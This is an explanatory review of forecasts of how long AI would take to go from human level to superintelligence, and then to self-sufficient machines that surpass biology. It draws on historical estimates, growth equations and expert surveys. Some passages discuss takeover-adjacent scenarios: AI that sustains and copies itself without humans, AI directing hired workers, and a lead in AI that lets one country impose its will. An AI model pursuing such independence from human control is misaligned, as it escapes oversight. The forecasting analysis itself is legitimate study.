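# How long from human-level AI to superintelligence, and from there to machines that surpass biology: the estimates and how they changed

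## What is being measured, and why the end points matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the thinking tasks people can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. Most long-range AI forecasts give a date for AGI. Since the 1960s, forecasters have also estimated how long two later steps will take, though in a smaller body of work. The first interval is from AGI to ASI. The second is from ASI to machines that exceed living things at physical work, energy use, repair and reproduction.

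Forecasters call the first step "takeoff", which is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition, the time from AGI to superintelligence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But the forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls both terms "very slippery" in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). The length of takeoff matters because it is the time people have to react. Cotra argues that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the first country to reach AGI could probably impose its will on the rest.

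Estimates of the first interval run from a few months to many decades. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about how AI will develop, but a good deal of it comes from people choosing different start and end points.

### The milestones in order

The term "AGI" has become too vague for measuring timelines. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and by the start of 2026 some commentators thought a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, already met that definition. Cotra disagreed because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but thought the word hardly worth arguing about. The policy researcher Helen Toner suggests replacing it with narrower milestones, such as fully automated AI research. She also considers "superintelligence" a fuzzy concept, though still a useful one.

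The most precise set of replacements comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The first five rows below come from that simulation, and the last two, which concern the physical world, come from other sources.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
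| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research, with research taste equal to that of the company's best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed that best researcher by twice the margin between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all thinking tasks |
| ASI | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin between the best and the median professional, at virtually all thinking tasks |
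| Self-sufficient AI | Maintain and expand itself, with its own robots, factories and power, without any human labour |
| Machines that outdo organisms | Exceed living things at physical work, energy use, repair and reproduction |

Research taste here means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. TED-AI is a strict definition of AGI, and the AI Futures Project treats the two terms as synonyms in the charts of its summer 2026 update. An AI meets the project's working test for TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

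"Twice the margin" has a definite meaning. Write *s* for the number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) by which a researcher's skill differs from the median at the company. An AI counts as a SIAR when

$$s_{\text{SIAR}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

The median is at zero, so a SIAR must be three times as far from it as the best human researcher. If the best researcher is at three standard deviations, roughly one person in 740, the SIAR is at nine. A bell curve would put fewer than one person in a billion billion there, and nobody that capable has ever lived. The definition gives the simulation a numerical threshold, but it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a real system meets it. The definition of ASI applies the same doubling to nearly every kind of thinking.

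The order of the rows is a best guess. SAR probably comes before TED-AI because an AI could automate AI research while still being poor at, say, interpreting images. But the AI Futures Project calls the step in its model from research skill to general skill very rough. Self-sufficient AI could also arrive before ASI if robots and factories advance quickly enough.

Definitions have also changed while the names stayed the same. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, started from a superhuman coder (SC). That milestone required an AI company to be able to run, on 5% of its computing power, 30 times as many AI agents as it had human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) included the same two factors of 30. By December 2025 the project had dropped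 those factors from the SAR definition, and a SAR only had to match a staff made up entirely of top researchers. A "SAR to ASI" interval from April 2025 therefore starts at a more capable system than one from December, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### How end points stretch or shrink the first interval

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the end points about as far apart as anyone. They define AGI as a system that performs like a median human on most thinking tasks. Their ASI must reliably beat hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They note that a system at expert level in every area would fall between the two. So TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project treats as the start of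 AGI, comes well after the start of Genewein and colleagues' interval.

Suppose AI reaches the level of a median person in 2028 and of top experts in 2031, meets the AI Futures Project's test for ASI in 2032, and outperforms whole research fields in 2034. Two forecasters who agreed on all these dates could still report different lengths for the first interval, from human-level AI to superintelligence. One could report one year (2031 to 2032) and the other six (2028 to 2034), because they chose different end points.

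Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it would under a stricter definition. A forecast of AGI next year followed by a slow takeoff may therefore describe the same future as a forecast of AGI in six years followed by a fast one.

Some published takeoff figures do not cover the first interval, from AGI to superintelligence. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Tom Davidson wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2023, estimated how many years would pass between the point where AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the point where it could take over all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. The median estimate was about three years. That period ends at AGI, where the first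 interval begins. Davidson's best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence was less than one year. He acknowledged that the 20% starting point was arbitrary, explaining that a 5% threshold might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

Others start later. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, defines takeoff as the time from SAR to ASI and beyond. The AI Futures Project often counts from AC instead. In the project's model, an AI must be an AC to qualify as a SAR, so counting from AC never gives a shorter takeoff than counting from SAR.

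An end point can also be defined by what AI can do or by what people use it for. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. They note that when American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged adoption by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for electricity is a weak guide to the lag for AI.

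The wording of a question can matter as much as any of this. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the need for economic deployment. That explanation is doubtful, because the AI Futures Project gives the survey's second milestone as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which concerns what machines could do rather than whether they are deployed. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable. The respondents were probably reacting to the phrasing, which would also distort any interval computed from such dates.

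Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by its results. She supposes that AI has automated all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, each calendar year would then bring. On a fast view, AI improves itself for some months and then delivers centuries of technology within months, weeks or even days. On a slow view, the change takes years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or just to avoid stagnation. This measure is easier to picture than "much better than the best humans", but it does not separate the two intervals, since new batteries and robots depend on laboratories and factories as well as on thinking.

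### What "surpassing biology" could mean

The second interval is harder to measure because "surpassing biology" is not a standard survey question. Forecasters have mostly addressed related questions, and much of the writing on superintelligence does not extend to the physical world. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, exclude progress in general robotics.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, raises several possible meanings of surpassing biology. One is dexterity, where Lee says current robots do not come close to the human hand, with its dense touch sensors and many degrees of freedom. Another is energy use and endurance. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body, with food, works for decades. A third is self-repair, since a cut finger heals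 itself, unlike a worn elbow motor. Speed of reproduction is another possible measure. In an essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra imagines that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Machines may pass some of these tests decades before others. Lee compares this to flight, where aeroplanes are in some respects far more sophisticated than birds, yet nobody knows how to build a bird, with its energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Under the strict definition, the second interval ends only when machines have passed every test, so adding a test can lengthen the interval but cannot shorten it.

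Independence from human labour is the meaning that people have actually forecast. Cotra asks whether AI systems and their machines could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, refine it into silicon, etch chips and replace worn-out robots. Cotra thinks this more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Reaching this milestone depends on deployment as well as capability, because an AI that could run a power station still depends on people if they are the ones running it.

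Machines could be self-sufficient without being superior to organisms. A population of steel robots and conventional chip factories might survive without people and still take years to double, far longer than bacteria take. Cotra also asks about a weaker form of self-sufficiency, in which an AI population relies on a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's directions. Lee accepts that some such arrangement could be possible a decade or more before full independence, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, cables and crawl spaces are scattered across the world and each needs someone on site.

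The two intervals can also overlap. On the slow view of takeoff that Cotra describes, AI improves itself rapidly only after machines have also automated the physical side of its production. Much of the work of the second interval would then be done before superintelligence arrived, which would make that interval look short.

### Medians, ranges and conditions

Forecasters usually report a spread of possibilities. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, and the interquartile range covers the middle half, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The median alone can mislead. In Davidson's simulation it was 2.9 years, but a fifth of the results fell below 1.2 years, a fifth were above 7.6, and a small share exceeded 28. In a survey, the same terms often describe the spread of answers across people, which measures how much respondents disagree and is a poor guide to how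 unsure each of them is.

A conditional forecast estimates what would follow if a particular thing happened. Davidson's percentiles include only the simulated histories in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would exist in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training would stop growing. On those assumptions, their median dates were July 2027 for SAR, November 2027 for SIAR and April 2028 for ASI, with an 80% range for ASI from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They were forecasting a takeoff of about one year, and ASI's actual arrival date would also depend on when the coder arrived. Since the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any slowdown imposed by a government.

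It is tempting to take someone's median date for ASI, subtract the median date for AGI, and call the result the expected interval. This can go badly wrong. Imagine three equally likely worlds:

| | AGI | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| World B | 2035 | 2065 | 30 years |
| World C | 2060 | 2061 | 1 year |
| Median | 2035 | 2061 | 1 year |

The median dates are 26 years apart, but the median gap is one year. The median AGI date comes from world B and the median ASI date from world C, so subtracting one from the other gives a gap that occurs in none of the worlds. With other numbers, the difference between the median dates can be smaller than the median gap. Averages avoid this problem because the difference between the average dates equals the average gap, which here is 10 years and 8 months. But forecasters can seldom use averages, because any probability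 of "never" makes the average infinite, and Lee, for example, puts 10 or 20% on self-sufficient AI never arriving.

Subtracting the starting date from the median end date gives the median interval when the starting date is fixed. Every simulation by Kokotajlo and Lifland starts in March 2027, so the 13 months from then to their median date for ASI is the median interval. When the starting date is uncertain, forecasters have to estimate the gap directly, or simulate both dates together and record the gap in each run.

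The estimates themselves come from four kinds of work, and none of them has a track record on the event in question:

- **Asking people:** surveys, expert panels and forecasting sites collect judgments about dates, probabilities or the gap itself.
- **Extrapolating hardware:** forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain performs and project when machines will match it and then exceed it.
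- **Modelling research feedback:** researchers write equations for how quickly AI would improve once it does AI research, set against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
- **Modelling physical production:** researchers calculate how fast robots, factories and power plants could build more of themselves.

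## 1965 to 2005: first estimates from the speed of brains and computers

The best-known early argument for a short first interval comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

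That argument starts with a machine already well beyond people. Good's only remark about the earlier step, from human level to ultraintelligence, concerned its cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". If the price of computing halves every two years, a machine that costs twice as much will cost the same as the original two years later, so the remark implies an interval of about two years at most. Good gave no reason for the factor of two. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had estimated an even smaller extra cost, "a further small percentage increase" to get from a machine baby to a baby Newton.

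Good changed his dates more than he changed this reasoning. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that in 1959 Good guessed a useful artificial brain was 20 years away, with a range of about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 Good expected the intelligence explosion in 1978. By 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000, and by 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years.

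A more explicit early estimate of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence is probably worthless. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting that a machine would have average human intelligence within eight years, reach genius level a few months later, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Minsky denied saying this, and Muehlhauser lists enough other errors in the article to make the denial believable.

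### Counting a brain's operations

In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec began to calculate when computers would match the brain. He estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, then extended the trend in computing power per dollar to find the year when a machine at a chosen price would perform as many.

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's first estimate, from comparing switching in brains and circuits, was a trillion operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could then do.

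Later he worked from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

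The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. The weak point is the assumption that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

Moravec used versions of this calculation in two books, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains what changed between them.

| | *Mind Children* (1988) | *Robot* (1999) |
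|---|---|---|
| Scaling from retina to brain | By number of neurons | By volume |
| Operations per second for a brain | $10^{13}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Price of the matching computer | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Date | 2020 or 2030 | About 2030 |

The second target required ten times the computing at a tenth of the price, or a hundred times as much computing per dollar, yet the date moved by a decade at most. This was mostly because computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had expected. In 2009 he extended the forecast to another 20 or 30 years because he thought the fall in costs had slowed. Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found recent prices in line with his earlier forecast.

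In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's computing power starting from individual neurons. He multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about $10^{17}$ operations per second. He treated this as close to an upper bound and Moravec's $10^{14}$ as a lower one. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

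Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, but with growth that fast, the difference changes the predicted date by only 10 to 15 years. This makes the method appealing, and later growth models reuse brain-computation estimates for much the same reason.

### What the famous dates refer to

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. These dates are for the end of the first interval, and a machine equal to people, which marks its start, would come only shortly before. He also asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the singularity, and said he had only analogies, such as the rise of humankind among the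 animals.

Bostrom's date is also for superintelligence, which he defined in much the same way as ASI. He made a case for its arrival by about 2033 and gave several reasons why it would soon follow human-level AI. AIs would help build better AIs, funding would rise, and a skill learned by one AI could be copied to others without repeating the training. Even without new software, hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would make an AI think eight times as fast after four and a half years.

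Bostrom called that last result "weak superintelligence". It falls short of his own definition of superintelligence, because a faster mind is not necessarily a better one. Vinge had made the same distinction, doubting that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight even after living the equivalent of a thousand years. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had been outlining one side of the argument and that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50% likely.

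In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, by holding a conversation that judges could not tell from a person's, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He expected machines to pass human level soon after reaching it. The 16 years between his dates are often misread as his estimate of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. 2045 is when, by his projections, the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. That threshold concerns the total amount of computing in the world and is far beyond the first AI to outthink the best people.

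### From one brain's worth of computing to a thousand

Suppose a machine has just matched one brain. If computing power at a given price doubles every $D$ years, the time until the same money buys a thousand brains' worth is

$$T = D \times \log_2 1000 \approx 10D$$

Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take 10 years if the doubling time is one year, 15 years if it is 18 months, and 20 years if it is two years. The last figure matches the thousandfold gain every twenty years that Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) reported for most of the twentieth century.

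All these figures assume that people go on improving computers at the old pace. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, had already dropped that assumption. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began with a machine near human level in fields such as mathematics and science. He allowed about ten years for building ten thousand copies, enough to equal the whole community of computer scientists. From there he used two equations:

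$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Here $c$ is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human one counted as 1. Computing power per dollar is $x$, which also starts at 1, and $R$ is yearly spending, measured so that $R = 1$ would buy a second community in a year at starting prices. The constant $A$ is set so that $x$ doubles every four years while the community stays at its original size. More researchers make computers cheaper faster, and cheaper computers mean more artificial researchers. Together the equations give

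$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Because of the squared term, $c$ reaches infinity in a finite time. With $R = 0.1$ that takes about 11 years. With ten times the spending it takes about four and a half years, and with a tenth, more than 21. In the 11-year case, the community needs over five years to double, and it passes a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before $c$ becomes infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and limited his estimate to a hundredfold gain. In total, his path from a human-level machine to one far beyond the scientific community therefore takes about 21 years, much longer than the intervals his successors expected.

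Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a simpler version famous in a 1996 essay. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next one takes half as long:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

In *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, Papworth quotes a version of the essay that gives the date as 2021. At a constant pace of one doubling every two years, a thousandfold gain takes 20 years. Under Yudkowsky's assumption, it takes about a day and a half short of four years.

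The economist Hanson (1996) replied on a mailing list that computer power does not equal smartness, and that the doubling needed a more detailed argument. Such an argument is needed because the result depends on each doubling taking the same amount of research. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, the extra difficulty would exactly cancel the extra speed, and doublings would still arrive every two years. Faster thinkers would also have to wait for chip factories that run no faster than before. Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that the scenario was not a plausible forecast. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and thought it too pessimistic because it included gains in speed but not in intelligence.

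### Robots, molecular machines and the second interval

Moravec's 1994 talk is one of the few early forecasts to cover both the time from human-level AI to superintelligence and the time from there to machines that surpass biology. He expected general-purpose robots to pass through four generations of about a decade each.

| Years | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
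| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS | Primate | Rehearsing tasks in an internal simulation |
| 2030–2040 | 30 million MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

Moravec's estimates of the last figure varied. A year earlier, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) gave 3 million MIPS for the same generation, and his 1998 arithmetic implies 100 million.

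The fourth generation of robots would have the general competence of people and would design its own successors. Moravec expected robots to "surpass humanity in mind and body" in about fifty years, or around 2044. That implies roughly 4 to 14 years between human-level machines and machines that surpass people both mentally and physically. He thought physical skills were harder than reasoning, because evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand. He therefore expected robots to acquire physical skills slowly, from the bottom up, while the AI industry perfected machine reasoning over the same decades. The fourth generation would combine the two, so physical ability would not need extra time to catch up.

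But surpassing the human body is an easier test than surpassing living things. Moravec placed the more lifelike feats in a period he labelled "2100 and beyond", when small "seed" colonies would land on asteroids and use local material and sunlight to grow into facilities of almost any size. The second interval lasts half a century or more if it ends with those feats.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a much faster route to the same end. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, molecular machines that would place atoms precisely to build objects and copies of themselves. Cells contain molecular machines that make proteins from genetic instructions, and Drexler argued that engineers could surpass them by using stronger materials and designs that evolution never reached. The replicator he gave as an example would copy itself in about a thousand seconds, roughly the time a bacterium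 needs. The chemist Richard Smalley later disputed that such assemblers could work.

Assemblers would shorten the timeline by removing the wait for conventional factories. In his 1998 post, Yudkowsky guessed that the singularity would follow "between one hour and one year" after an AI with superhuman scientific ability. His estimate starts from an AI already past human level, so it is closer to an estimate of the second interval, from superintelligence to machines that surpass biology, than of the first. He said he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology, was relying on Drexler for the speed of the machinery, and knew of nobody with the expertise to project the whole curve.

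### How the method fared

The method predicted hardware speeds well. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second by October 2005, within the period when Bostrom expected computers to match the lower estimate of the brain's speed. IBM's Summit passed $10^{17}$ in 2018, within the period he gave for the upper estimate.

The abilities expected to come with faster hardware did not arrive on schedule. Bostrom noted in 2005 that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough, although supercomputers now exceeded Moravec's figure for the brain. In 2004 Moravec's company, Seegrid, was building vehicles with onboard computers that ran about a billion operations per second, the 1,000 MIPS he had specified for the first generation of robots. He now compared their brainpower to a guppy's. They could find their own way around, but they were far from the general-purpose machines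 that were meant to cook, clean and assemble other robots.

Part of the gap comes from who owns the fast machines. Bostrom allowed up to ten years for brain-scale computers to reach AI researchers, who had worked with about 1 MIPS for decades as their budgets shrank. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, Hanson argued that if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, a field could advance faster by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

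A larger problem is that hardware trends are compatible with almost any interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need the largest computer in the world, and further progress will depend on the falling price of computing, which takes 10 to 20 years to yield a thousandfold gain. If the software comes late, as McCarthy's view of the problem would suggest, computers will already be far more powerful than a brain, and the first human-level program could almost immediately run much faster than a person or in thousands of copies. Vinge thought the late case more likely, since writing the software would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation". Yudkowsky also moved away from the hardware argument and later wrote that his kind of singularity "has little to do with Moore's Law", the trend for chips to double in power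 every year or two.

No one knows how much a thousandfold gain in computing power would increase intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that Kurzweil saw exponential curves everywhere. Chess partly supports this complaint. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while their computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Linear improvement can still overtake people quickly. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and about a decade later the best human players had no realistic chance against the best programs.

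## 2009 to 2023: what AI researchers said when surveyed

Hardware trends fit almost any length of time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Another way to estimate this interval is to ask AI researchers. Early polls asked only about human-level AI. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long machines would take to show adult human intelligence, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Since 2009, several teams have also asked what would come after human-level AI, and how soon.

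### Two early surveys

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the views of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2009. They gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and reaching superhuman intelligence. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grade level, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last or at the same time as other milestones, which leaves open the possibility of no gap between human-level and superhuman AI.

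The researchers disagreed about the order of the remaining milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its mental superiority to pass for a person. If so, an AI could be far ahead of people in science before it passed the usual test of human-level intelligence, and the interval from human-level AI to superintelligence would have no clear starting point.

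The same respondents expected $100 billion a year of extra funding to make little difference. This matters because the case for a short interval assumes that much more research effort, supplied by AIs, would bring much faster progress. But some of their reasons, such as scholars turning to administration and money-making, would not apply to AIs doing research. The group was also small, and AI Impacts, in *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), considers the attendees expert but probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

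Müller and Bostrom asked about the interval directly in 2012 and 2013. Their version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents assumed that such a machine would exist at some point. They then gave the probability that, within two years and within 30 years, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers varied widely between the four groups:

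| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

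Müller and Bostrom summarised the results as showing that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. That holds for the pooled answers, but the most-cited authors gave it only even odds. The pooled figure is high because the largest group of respondents came from conferences devoted to building general AI. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, similarly criticised the survey's dates for HLMI, noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI.

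The mean answers were 19% for two years and 62% for 30 years, closer together than the medians. So a minority thought a very fast takeoff was much more likely than the typical respondent did.

People who thought the subject confused may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them for answers and got three. On the whole, those three did not expect HLMI later than the original respondents did, but three people are too few to support a conclusion, and the comparison covered only the date of HLMI.

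### Three surveys with the same questions

Katja Grace led larger surveys for AI Impacts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The team wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, covering two machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022 and six venues in 2023. The 2023 survey paid each participant $50. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

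AI Impacts used a much stricter definition of HLMI than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to beat human workers at every task, which taken literally includes plumbing and surgery. The interval to superintelligence therefore starts later than it would if AI only had to match people at thinking, and one would expect it to be shorter.

The team asked about what would happen after HLMI in three ways. The wording below comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

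- **Vastly better machines:** how likely is machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and within thirty?
- **Explosive technological improvement:** how likely is the global rate of technological improvement to "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence, over the same two periods?
- **The intelligence explosion argument:** if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. How likely is this argument to be broadly correct?

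The table gives the median answers, with Müller and Bostrom's for comparison. The AI Impacts dates in the last two rows come from averaging the respondents' probability curves.

| | 2012–13 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents (response rate) | 170 (31%) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years | 75% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
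| Explosive improvement within 2 years | – | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive improvement within 30 years | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | – | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Even odds of HLMI by | 2040 | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that all occupations are automatable by | – | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed each person only some of the questions. In each wave, between 213 and 386 people answered each question about the aftermath of HLMI, far fewer than the total number of respondents.

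### The date moved and the interval did not

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave almost the same dates as the rest, so the change of venues does not explain the shift. The medians for what follows HLMI did not change over this period. The only one that changed between 2016 and 2023 was the probability of machines vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI. It rose from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved by one year.

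This is consistent, because the interval questions ask people to assume that HLMI already exists. A researcher impressed by ChatGPT could decide that HLMI was closer without changing their mind about the pace of progress afterwards. However, the hardware arguments of the 1990s imply that an earlier HLMI should mean a longer interval, because further gains would have to wait for cheaper computers. The respondents' answers about the interval did not shift in either direction.

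The stability may also be partly due to rounding. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 10% or 20% even when many individual answers change. In 2016 the middle half of respondents gave answers from 1% to 25% for the chance of vastly better machines within two years, and from 5% to 50% for the chance of explosive improvement over the same period.

None of these questions gives a length for the interval, but one can make a rough estimate by drawing a straight line between the two medians. For 2022 and 2023, the chance of vastly better machines reaches 50% after

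$$2 + 28 \times \frac{50 - 10}{60 - 10} \approx 24 \text{ years}$$

The same calculation gives 30 years for 2016 and about 19 for Müller and Bostrom's survey. The straight line is a guess, since nobody gave a probability for any year in between, but the typical researcher seems to have expected a gap of decades. By comparison, the *AI 2027* forecast put about one year between a superhuman coder and superintelligence.

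The end point is also easier to reach than it sounds. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so machines no cleverer than the first HLMI would qualify if they cost a tiny fraction of a human wage. For work done on a computer, 30 more years of falling hardware prices would probably make them that cheap. Robots may not get cheaper as fast, but a median of 60% is still surprisingly low under that definition. Many respondents were probably answering a vaguer question about whether AI would become much more impressive.

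Over both periods, respondents thought explosive improvement in technology was more likely than machines vastly better than humans. These answers are compatible, because millions of AI workers, each about as good as a capable human scientist, might speed up technology tenfold without any of them being superintelligent. The question about technology is the closest the surveys come to covering the second interval, from superintelligence to machines that surpass living things, although faster technology falls far short of machines that repair and reproduce themselves better than organisms do.

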